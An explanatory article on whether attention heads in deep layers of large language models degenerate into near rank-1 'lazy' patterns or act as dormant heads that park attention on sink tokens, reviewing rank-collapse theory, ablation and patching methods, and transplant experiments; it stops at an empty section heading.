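# Do attention heads lose their function in large language models? The attention-degeneration dispute and the circuit evidence

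## What an attention head does and how its function is tested

Large language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In many trained models, most heads in the deeper layers direct much of their attention at a single token, usually the first, whatever it is. Researchers disagree about what this means. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, argue that attention degenerates in the deeper layers, where almost every token attends in the same way (the attention matrix is near rank-1), and that such layers are redundant. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, argue that many of these heads are dormant, writing almost nothing on one kind of text but contributing on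 another. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to shrink a model, because a cut that does no harm on encyclopaedia articles may remove an ability that only shows on computer code. It also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes, because much of that work traces a model's behaviour to particular heads.

### One head, step by step

A transformer holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Attention heads, and the feed-forward networks that alternate with them, read from it and add their results back.

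Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. From it a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the three matrices hold weights learned in training. (Most models rescale $x_i$ first, which makes no difference to the argument.) The head then scores every pair of positions by the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever position $j$ comes after position $i$, so that no token can draw on text that follows it. Softmax turns the remaining scores in each row into weights:

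$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The weights for one head and one text form the attention matrix $A$. Each row belongs to the token that attends and each column to a token that receives attention. Finally, the head averages the value vectors using the weights in row $i$, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

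Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as stacked together and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as running each head separately and summing the outputs. A head is therefore a sensible unit of study, because an experimenter can delete or replace its term in the sum without altering the layer's other heads.

The algebra also splits a head into two parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split by imagining a model that is run once to record its attention matrices and again with those matrices frozen. In a transformer built from attention layers alone, the remaining computation is then linear. Because the two parts are separate, two heads with identical attention matrices can write quite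 different things. A head can also give 95 per cent of its attention to a token and write almost nothing, provided that token's value vector is close to zero and the other five per cent adds up to little. Much of the dispute concerns this second possibility, because an attention matrix reflects only the query-key half of the head.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

Softmax makes every row of the attention matrix sum to 1, so a head must distribute a total weight of 1 across the tokens even when none of them is relevant to what it does. Lowering all the scores doesn't help, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from every score in a row, for example, multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^{-10}$, which cancels. If five tokens all have the same low score, each still receives a weight of 0.2.

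Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, proposed that models deal with the constraint by sending unneeded attention to the first few tokens, which the causal mask leaves visible to nearly all later ones. They named such tokens attention sinks. One of their experiments shows that the meaning of these tokens matters little. They ran Llama-2-13B on a long book with only the 1,024 most recent tokens kept in memory, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent brought it down to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60.

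The share of heads that have a sink depends on the threshold used. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink on the first token if that token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. By that standard, 77 per cent of heads in GPT2-XL and 99 per cent in LLaMA3-8B have one. A head can pass this test with almost 70 per cent of its attention going elsewhere, so these figures do not show that the first token receives most of the attention. Heavy attention is also not quite enough to make a token a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, emphasises that a sink attracts far more attention than its content or its contribution to the task would warrant.

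### Heads that share keys and values

In multi-head attention, the original design, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, mainly to save memory when the model generates text. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares the two designs in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families. Pythia-6.9B has 32 heads per layer, each with its own three matrices. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only 4 key-value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value head.

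Those seven still have seven different attention matrices, because their queries differ. Deleting one query head's output removes only that head's contribution, whereas deleting a key-value head, as Venkatesh points out, disrupts every query head that shares it. The claim that a task fails after removing "one head" is therefore much weaker if that head was a shared key-value head. Researchers comparing head counts between older and newer models first have to check whether each count refers to query heads or key-value heads.

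### Attention weights as evidence

The easiest way to study a head is to run text through the model and look at the head's attention matrix. If the head always attends to the previous token, or from a pronoun to a name, that pattern suggests what the head might do.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts a 2019 exchange about whether such pictures explain anything. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that the most heavily attended tokens were often not the ones a prediction depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can look sensible to a person without matching what the model computes, and that only the match is relevant to causal claims.

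A head's attention pattern also doesn't show how much the head affects the model's output. A large weight on a token with a tiny value vector moves almost no information. Even when the head writes something substantial, later layers may not use it, or another head may cancel it out. So neither side of the dispute can prove that a head is useful or useless from its attention pattern alone, however tidy or monotonous that pattern is.

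### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its output during a run and seeing how this affects the prediction. The simplest method is ablation, which has several forms. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another input.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a head writes the same large vector on every text, later layers have learned with that vector present, so zeroing it may do real damage. Mean ablation replaces the vector with an identical one and therefore has no effect. Both results are correct, but zero ablation measures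 the effect of the head's whole output, while mean ablation measures only the effect of the part that varies with the input. The second measurement is the relevant one for judging whether the head is processing the text.

Any ablation can also put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, in which case the unusual state causes part of the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda think that resampling from a real prompt tends to cause less of this damage. There is no standard practice, however. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that the details vary greatly between studies, and results from different papers are usually less comparable than the shared term "ablation" suggests. Later components may also compensate for the missing one, which is known as self-repair.

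### Activation patching, with an example

Ablating an attention head could show that it helps a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but not whether it handles the landmark, English grammar, or the expectation of a place name. Activation patching narrows this down by using two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the method as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. First, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the experimenter stores its activations. Next, it processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Finally, it processes the corrupted prompt again while the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

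The usual measure of the result is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives each possible next token before softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and here the logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery of the clean one:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

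The following numbers are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15 | 10 | +5 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, head A from the clean run | 14 | 11 | +3 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted prompt, head B from the clean run | 10.5 | 14.5 | −4 | −0.125 |

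Copying head A's clean activation recovers three quarters of the gap, (3 + 3) / (5 + 3), and the model now gives "Paris" the higher logit. Head A evidently carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. Head B's clean activation has a small negative effect, moving the output further towards "Rome". This effect would be easy to miss in probabilities. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, patching head B would lower the probability of "Paris" from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent, while patching head A would raise it to 95 per cent. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because probabilities can fail to reveal components that work against the right answer.

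A head can contribute to the model's output and still show a patching effect near zero, because patching measures only the difference between the two prompts. For example, a head that helps the model expect the name of a city does the same thing for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so it would score about zero however much it contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds for the prompts tested and doesn't support claims about the model's behaviour on other prompts. This restriction is serious for heads that may be active only on some inputs.

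The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Some studies add random noise to the encoding of the key words instead of swapping in other words. Zhang and Nanda used the same measure with both methods and found different sets of heads in GPT-2 small. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms.

### Direction, paths and circuits

The example copied a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which is the same operation as resample ablation, copies a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter who only corrupts heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters.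 Restoring either head in a corrupted run would bring back the right answer and show that the head matters. If the answer requires both heads, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one in a clean run loses the right answer.

Ordinary patching also lets a change spread through every later layer, so it doesn't show whether head A affects the output directly or through head B. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from head A. This precision is often necessary. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, on sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. They found only some of the heads that earlier researchers had identified with path patching and extensive manual inspection.

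A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. To confirm one, researchers replace all activations outside it with activations from corrupted prompts and check that the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers do not normally claim the circuit is the smallest that would pass this test. It may therefore include heads the task doesn't need, and inclusion is stronger evidence that a head matters when a separate test shows that disrupting that head impairs the behaviour. A head left out of the circuit may still be essential to another task.

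## The case that attention degenerates in deep layers

The idea that attention could degenerate in a deep network began with a theorem that predates the measurements on large language models. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied a network made only of attention layers. It has no feed-forward networks and no skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged and so create the residual stream. They proved that as the depth of such a network grows, the tokens' vectors converge to a single vector, so nothing distinguishes one token from another. This is called rank collapse because a table with the tokens' vectors as its rows has rank 1 when every row is the same.

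### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

A head gives each token a weighted average of value vectors, and averaging brings vectors closer together. Attention does this unusually fast because similarity reinforces itself. Similar tokens have similar queries, which produce similar attention weights, so the tokens receive nearly the same average.

Dong and colleagues made this precise by writing the table of token vectors as $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where $x$ is the part that all tokens share and $R$ holds the differences between them. Attention scores come from multiplying $X$ by itself, so they contain one term with two copies of $R$ and several simpler ones. Softmax cancels any term that is constant across a row, and only the term with two copies of $R$ can then make one row of the attention matrix differ from another. The head applies these attention weights to the token vectors, which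 brings in a third copy of $R$. As a result, each layer shrinks small differences roughly to their cube.

For a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the theorem is

$$\lVert R_L \rVert \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert R_0 \rVert^{3^L}$$

Here $R_0$ holds the differences in the input and $R_L$ those in the output, $\beta$ is a cap on the size of the weights, $d$ is the length of a query vector, and the bars stand for a measure of size based on the largest row and column sums. Since the exponent $3^L$ grows exponentially with depth, the convergence is doubly exponential. If the bracket equals 1 and the differences start at size 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The proof guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed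 it well beyond that range in standard architectures stripped down to their attention layers.

Extra heads do not help, and the reason is the most useful idea in the paper. Choose one head in each layer and call the sequence a path. The output of the whole network is the sum over all paths of

$$P_{\text{path}}\, X\, W_{\text{path}}$$

where $P_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the attention matrices along the path, which mixes tokens, and $W_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the value and output matrices, which acts on each token separately. Each path thus behaves like a network with a single head per layer. Twelve layers of twelve heads contain about nine trillion paths. Another layer would multiply that number by twelve, but it would also cube the differences that survive along each path, so the sum collapses anyway.

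### What stops the collapse

With skip connections, a path can bypass a layer. A network of $L$ layers with $H$ heads each then has $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. The single path with $l = 0$ bypasses every layer and delivers the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues showed that infinitely many settings of the weights now keep the tokens at least as distinct as they were in the input, at any depth. The simplest sets all the value weights to zero, so that attention adds nothing. They suspect that short paths prevent collapse in real transformers, which would make a deep model behave rather like a collection of shallow ones. That conjecture is the closest the 2021 paper comes to a claim about wasted depth. Feed-forward networks also slow the collapse, and the more they can amplify small differences between their inputs, the more they slow it.

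Dong and colleagues thought that layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token's vector to a standard length, "plays no role" because the value weights could absorb the rescaling. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this was a mistake, since normalisation applies a different factor to each token, whereas the value weights treat all tokens in the same way. They proved that even with normalisation, tokens converge if the value matrices only rotate vectors. With other value matrices, tokens can remain distinct through any number of layers. In an experiment on 32 Wikipedia excerpts, Wu and colleagues reduced BERT, an older language model, to its attention layers, and the differences between tokens vanished. Restoring layer normalisation alone was enough to preserve them.

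Wu and colleagues also extended the result to the causal masks used in GPT-style models. The original proof requires every token to attend to every other, which a causal mask prevents. They showed that attention without skip connections or normalisation still collapses under a mask, provided that all tokens can attend to some common token, directly or through intermediate ones. Under a causal mask, the first token is always such a token. Restricting attention to nearby tokens slows the collapse, because influence then takes several layers to cross the text.

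Cirrincione (2026) makes a further correction in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, a single-author preprint. Its theorem is that layer normalisation preserves the number of independent directions in which the tokens differ, so a normalisation step neither causes nor repairs a loss of rank. This is compatible with the finding that normalisation can prevent collapse, because rank measures the number of directions, not the distance between tokens. Two tokens a millionth apart still differ in one direction. Normalisation can therefore preserve rank at every step and still affect whether the distance shrinks towards zero over many steps. To hold exactly, the theorem needs one more condition than Cirrincione lists. Three tokens on a straight line that misses the origin differ in one direction, but normalisation moves them onto an arc, where they differ in two.

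Wu and colleagues followed the tokens' vectors through trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models and found that the vectors kept full rank in every layer. This is fairly clear evidence that complete collapse does not happen in these models. The vectors did crowd into a narrower region in deeper layers, however, so part of the tendency predicted by theory remains.

### Collapse at the start of training

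Rank collapse can still impair training from the start. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) examined networks with random initial weights. If all tokens have the same vector, a head produces the same average wherever it attends. Changing the query and key weights then has no effect on the output, so they receive no gradient (the signal that shows which way to adjust each weight) and the head cannot learn where to attend. The value weights still receive a gradient, so the head can still learn what to write.

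They also found that skip connections are a weaker safeguard than they appear. In their simplified model, every head attends evenly to all tokens and the feed-forward networks are linear. Their formulas imply that, without rescaling, the squared size of the tokens' shared component quadruples with each layer, while the squared size of their differences doubles. The differences never disappear, but after ten layers they are about 32 times smaller relative to the shared component than at the start. Noci and colleagues showed that multiplying what each layer adds by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$ prevents this, even in the limit of infinite depth.

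Long texts cause a similar problem within a single layer. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025) analysed a randomly initialised head as the number of tokens it reads grows. The largest singular value of its attention matrix approaches 1, while the second largest shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 makes the second value ten times smaller. Because the head has no learned preference among tokens, every token receives almost the same mixture as the text grows. Nait Saada and colleagues call this rank collapse in width, and they note that the earlier work on gradients had assumed it by treating attention as even. Their remedy is to subtract $1/T$, the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over a text of $T$ tokens, from every attention weight.

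### From similar tokens to similar attention

All of these theorems describe how similar the tokens' vectors become, whereas the claim about trained language models concerns attention matrices. The two kinds of collapse are not equivalent. Nearly identical tokens produce nearly identical rows of attention, but the converse does not hold in a network with skip connections. If every token attends only to the first one, a head adds the same vector $c$ at every position, and $x_i$ becomes $x_i + c$. The difference between any two tokens, $x_i - x_j$, does not change, even if every head in the layer behaves this way.

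Sanyal and colleagues accept that the earlier results do not apply directly to standard language models, which have skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward networks. They describe the 2021 theorem as a result about the rank of attention matrices, but it bounds the difference between tokens in the network's output. Their own case must depend on measurements, which they first posted in 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

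### Lazy layers in GPT-2

Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 patterns, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the strength of each pattern. Sanyal and colleagues define the approximate rank of an attention matrix as the smallest number of patterns that hold 90 per cent of the total squared strength:

$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sigma_i^2} \ge 0.90\right\}$$

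If the squared singular values were 80, 15 and 5, the strongest pattern would account for 80 per cent of the total and the strongest two for 95 per cent, so the approximate rank would be 2. With values of 92, 5 and 3, the rank would be 1.

They computed this number for every head on 100 excerpts of 100 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and averaged the results to get one rank per head. A layer's MaxRank is the highest rank among its heads, and a layer with a MaxRank of 1 is a lazy layer. This definition is strict, since a single head with more varied attention disqualifies a layer. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the MaxRank of the lazy layers hardly changed when Sanyal and colleagues varied the 90 per cent threshold between 80 and 95 per cent.

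In GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters), 22 of the last 24 layers had near rank-1 attention, compared with 3 of the last 12 in GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters). Sanyal and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis on FineWeb, another collection of web text. They also report many near rank-1 heads in other developers' models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

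XL and Medium differ in how much they were trained as well as in size. Sanyal and colleagues trained the GPT-2 models themselves for 100,000 steps each, with batches of 394,000 tokens for Medium and 128,000 for Large and XL. Medium therefore trained on about 39 billion tokens, and each of the bigger models on about 13 billion. GPT-2 Large finished with a higher validation loss (prediction error on held-out text) than Medium, 2.85 against 2.81, although it has twice as many parameters. Some of the low-rank attention in XL may therefore be a symptom of too little training for a model of that size.

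A near rank-1 matrix can take several forms, so Sanyal and colleagues added a measure of how far attention gathers in a few columns. The share of column $j$ is its sum of squared weights divided by the sum for the whole matrix:

$$\frac{\lVert A_{\cdot,j} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F^2}$$

They counted the columns needed to reach 90 per cent and averaged the count over the heads of each layer. In many deep layers of the GPT-2 models, one column was enough. In their pictures of GPT-2 XL, heads in layer 30 direct almost all their attention to the first token, while heads in layer 8 have more varied patterns. Both measures square the weights, so attention spread thinly over many tokens barely affects either.

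### Moving deep layers into new models

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether the lazy layers contain anything that another model could use, since low rank alone would not show that they are useless. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 Small for 100,000 steps, then initialized three four-layer models from its layers 1–4, 5–8, and 9–12 (the lazy ones). A fourth four-layer model started from random weights. All four then trained for 100,000 steps on the same data.

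| Starting weights | Average MaxRank of the source layers | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4 | 8.40 | 3.22 |
| Layers 5–8 | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| Layers 9–12 (lazy) | 1.22 | 3.23 |
| Random | – | 3.25 |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the lazy layers did about as well as random weights and therefore hold little transferable knowledge. Among the transplanted layers, the block with the highest rank did best and the block with the lowest rank did worst, which fits their view. But the whole range is only 0.06, or a perplexity of 24.3 against 25.8. The model built from lazy layers also finished closer to the one built from layers 1–4 (a gap of 0.01) than to the random one (a gap of 0.02). The table gives one value for each starting point, with no spread over repeated runs, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily reverse in another run. These numbers equally support the conclusion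 that the lazy layers transferred almost as much as the first four.

Tests on larger models produced wider gaps. Sanyal and colleagues initialized a 12-layer model with the deeper layers of GPT-2 Medium and an 18-layer model with those of GPT-2 Large, then trained each for 10,000 steps. Both learned about as slowly as models initialized with random weights, while models initialized with the first half of the same networks did substantially better. They also tried keeping layers 16–24 of GPT-2 Medium in their original positions and filling the earlier layers with random weights. The inherited layers made this model perform worse than one initialized entirely at random.

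These results show that deep layers transfer poorly, but specialisation could explain this without degenerate attention. A deep layer is trained to process a residual stream to which many earlier layers have added their outputs. At the bottom of a new model it receives bare token encodings instead, and above random layers it receives noise. Weights that worked well in their original position may therefore be a poor or harmful starting point in the new one.

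Layers 5–8 of GPT-2 Small count against the simplest form of this explanation, because they also lost the inputs they were trained on, yet they transferred best. Lost inputs may still matter more for a network's last layers, whose inputs have changed the most. In GPT-2 Small the last layers also have the lowest rank, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of depth. The test with GPT-2 Medium helps less than it seems to, because only 3 of that model's last 12 layers were near rank-1. If the 12 transplanted layers were the second half of the model, as the comparison with the first half implies, 9 of them were not lazy by the paper's definition, and they still transferred badly.

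Transplanting a layer also copies its feed-forward network, which the attention measures don't cover. Sanyal and colleagues tested the two parts separately when they initialized 16-layer models from the first 16 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Copying only the attention weights gave a loss of 2.84 and copying only the feed-forward weights gave 2.85, compared with 2.86 from random weights and 2.80 from copying both. The feed-forward weights contribute about as much as the attention weights, so when a layer transfers badly, its heads may not be the cause.

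Even with these reservations, the transplants support a practical version of the claim, namely that weights from the deep half of a trained GPT-2 are poor candidates for reuse. Sanyal and colleagues apply this in Inheritune, a training recipe that builds shallower models from the early layers of deeper ones.

### Why a head fixed on one token may stay there

Sanyal and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why training might fail to put lazy layers to use. If each of $T$ tokens gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to the same earlier token, the attention matrix lies within $\varepsilon\sqrt{2T}$ of an exactly rank-1 matrix. For 100 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that distance is 0.14, while the attention matrix itself has a norm of about 10.

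Collapse affects learning because of the shape of softmax. When a head's score for a token changes slightly, the attention weight $a$ on that token changes at a rate of $a(1-a)$. This rate is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, but about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99, so a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to changes in its scores. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the gradient reaching the scores is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the gradient at the attention weights, or 2 per cent in this example, and that the bounds on the gradients for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. They infer that collapse persists because a head fixed on one token receives too little signal to move away.

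Noci and colleagues also found vanishing gradients for queries and keys, but the cause was different. In their analysis, the gradients vanish because all tokens are alike, so it does not matter where the head attends. In the theorem on fixed heads, they vanish because softmax has saturated, however much the tokens differ.

In practice, such a head could still learn, for three reasons. First, the theorem applies to one text at a time, while training combines gradients from many. A head that fixes on the first token in most texts but attends elsewhere in a few still receives a useful signal from those few. Second, small gradients do not always produce small updates. Sanyal and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which offsets part of the shrinkage. Noci and colleagues suggest that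 transformers need optimisers of this kind because gradient sizes differ so much between queries and values. Third, the theorem covers only the query and key weights, so the value and output weights, which determine the head's output, can go on learning.

### Averaging or concentration

Heads fixed on the first token are also the usual sign of an attention sink, so one could object that Sanyal and colleagues have rediscovered sinks under another name. They reply that they do see sinks, but that nothing meaningful remains beyond the sink token because all the other tokens receive nearly equal attention. If they are right, a lazy head has no preference among the other words of the text, which is a stronger claim than that a sink exists.

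The evidence for this remaining uniformity is mostly visual. For GPT-2 Medium, Sanyal and colleagues show attention maps averaged over three texts of 40 tokens. Averaging would blur any pattern that depends on the words, since related words appear at different positions in different texts. For example, a head that linked each pronoun to its noun could look almost uniform in the averaged map.

Sanyal and colleagues also describe lazy attention in two opposite ways. In their introduction, they describe it as near-uniform averaging across the sequence, but in their appendices they describe it as concentration in a single column, which is what their gradient theorem assumes. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), a study of randomly initialised networks, treats these patterns as separate faults. Uniform attention to all tokens leads to rank collapse, whereas in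 entropy collapse, attention stays fixed on a few tokens whatever the input. The theorems about representations that form the background to the lazy-layer claim mostly concern uniform averaging, so they lend little support to a claim about heads that fix on one token.

Because GPT-2 uses a causal mask, its low ranks must come mainly from concentration on the first token or another early one, rather than from even averaging. The first token can attend only to itself, so the top row of every attention matrix is 1 followed by zeros. If the matrix has rank exactly 1, every other row is a multiple of that one, and since each row sums to 1, they are all identical. Every token then attends only to the first. With perfectly even averaging, the second token gives each visible token a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. For 100 tokens, the largest singular value of that matrix accounts for only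 about half of the sum of squared singular values, far short of 90 per cent.

The two patterns also differ in what the head outputs. A head that averages evenly adds the mean of the value vectors it can attend to. That mean depends on the text and gives later layers a rough summary of which words have occurred, even though the head doesn't favor any of them. A head fixed on the first token adds that token's value vector, multiplied by $W_O$, at every position. The first token can attend only to itself, so this vector is the same for all texts that begin with the same token. Neither approximate rank nor column share shows whether the vector is large or close to zero.

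## The case that sink attention is how a head does nothing until it is needed

The effect of a head fixed on the first token depends on the vector it writes from there. Guo and colleagues measured that vector in Llama 3.1-8B, where, as in many models, every text begins with a special start marker. For each token they computed $W_O v_j$, which is what a head would write if it gave that token all its attention. The start marker received most of the attention in the deep layer they examined, but its vectors were on average much smaller than those of other tokens, which they call a value-state drain. They found the same combination of high attention and small vectors across 128 short excerpts from Wikipedia. A head that puts nearly all its weight on such a token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

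This suggests another explanation for near rank-1 attention, which is that the head has nothing to add for the current text. Softmax still forces it to attend somewhere, so it attends to the start marker, where attention has no effect. On another text, the same head may attend elsewhere and write something that later layers use. Guo and colleagues call such a head active-dormant.

### How a head writes nothing

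To do nothing, a head needs a sink with a small value vector, and it must also attend to that sink from almost any position. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys score highly because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, even though the keys are unusually short, which should lower their scores. The researchers compare the effect to a bias, a constant added whatever the input. In one first-layer head of Llama 3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues found that the queries were nearly perpendicular to every key except the start marker's.

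The sink's score then acts as a threshold that another token has to exceed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the start marker scores 10 and each of 100 other tokens scores 0. The marker receives 99.5 per cent of the attention. If one of the other tokens matches the query and scores 15, that token receives 99.3 per cent, and the head writes that token's value vector instead. The same query and key weights produce both results, so nothing else has to turn the head on or off.

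Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, state precisely when a sink must have a small value vector. Suppose a head gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to a sink $s$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, with all lengths measured after multiplication by $W_O$. Then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

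This is because the other tokens can contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, which is too little to cancel a long vector from the sink. With $V_{\max}=1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 99 per cent of the attention on the sink, the sink's vector can be no longer than about 0.02. By the same reasoning, a strong sink with a tiny value vector guarantees a tiny output.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the sink takes a smaller share of the attention. When the sink takes 80 per cent, the limit rises to 0.26. At 30 per cent, the threshold Gu and colleagues use to count sinks, the limit exceeds 2 and is no longer a constraint.

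### A head that copies at some tokens and rests at others

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on their Bigram-Backcopy task, which is simple enough to follow completely. Each sequence opens with a start marker, followed by characters from a 64-character vocabulary. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. Three common characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. The character after a trigger repeats the one before it, so "h" followed by "e" leads to another "h".

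A feed-forward network can learn the ordinary probabilities because they depend only on the current character. Copying requires fetching a character from an earlier position, which only attention can do. Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward network, and it reached near-optimal accuracy. At triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At most other characters, it attended to the start marker, whose value vector was the smallest in the sequence.

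They then removed each component in turn. Without the head, the model copied worse than random guessing but predicted ordinary characters no worse than before. Without the feed-forward network, its predictions of ordinary characters were nearly random, but it still copied well above chance. The model therefore needed the head at only three of the 64 characters, and a test on text without triggers would have made the head seem useless.

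### How the sink and the small value reinforce each other

Early in training, the head's attention at ordinary characters is not yet concentrated on the start marker, so it adds fragments of earlier text to predictions that the feed-forward network already gets right. To analyse what happens next, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ordinary probabilities are already correct and that an ordinary character gives the start marker a score of $\alpha$ and everything else a score of 0. If character $k$ has occurred $M_k$ times among $M$ characters, the head adds

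$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k M_k \xi_k e_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

to the logits. Here $\beta$ is the start marker's value vector, $\xi_k$ is the strength of character $k$'s value, and $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 for that character and 0 for the rest. The sum over $k$ is the unwanted leakage from earlier text.

Training can reduce the leakage by raising $\alpha$. Guo and colleagues prove that if every entry of $\beta$ is fixed at the same number, $\alpha$ grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$, where $t$ is training time. So $e^\alpha$ grows like $\sqrt{t}$, and the attention left on other characters eventually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, which means that halving it takes four times as much training.

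With $\alpha$ fixed at a high value, training instead flattens $\beta$ until its entries are almost equal. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax output, so a flat vector has no effect even if it is not exactly zero. Flattening also shortens the vector, because the random differences between its entries disappear. With 64 characters, it ends at roughly an eighth of its initial length.

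Each change strengthens the pressure for the other, which Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement. Once the start marker's value is harmless, moving attention there is an easy way to stop the leakage. With most attention on the marker, any unevenness in its value spoils nearly every ordinary prediction, so training removes the unevenness. Their proof follows one quantity at a time and allows stable solutions with a weak sink, so it does not establish that a strong one must form, though the models they trained did develop strong sinks.

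The small transformer had nearly mastered both rules after 1,000 steps, but its sink kept strengthening until around step 100,000. This matters for the dispute with Sanyal and colleagues because it means that attention can become more concentrated with training without a loss of ability. The vanishing gradient they describe also appears in this model, where $\alpha$ grows more slowly because its gradient shrinks. The head still copies at triggers, because its queries there produce different scores.

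If the sink forms because softmax forces the head to put its attention somewhere, a function that lets the weights total zero should remove it. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model learned both rules within 200 steps, the start marker attracted no attention, and its value vector did not shrink.

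### Evidence from trained language models

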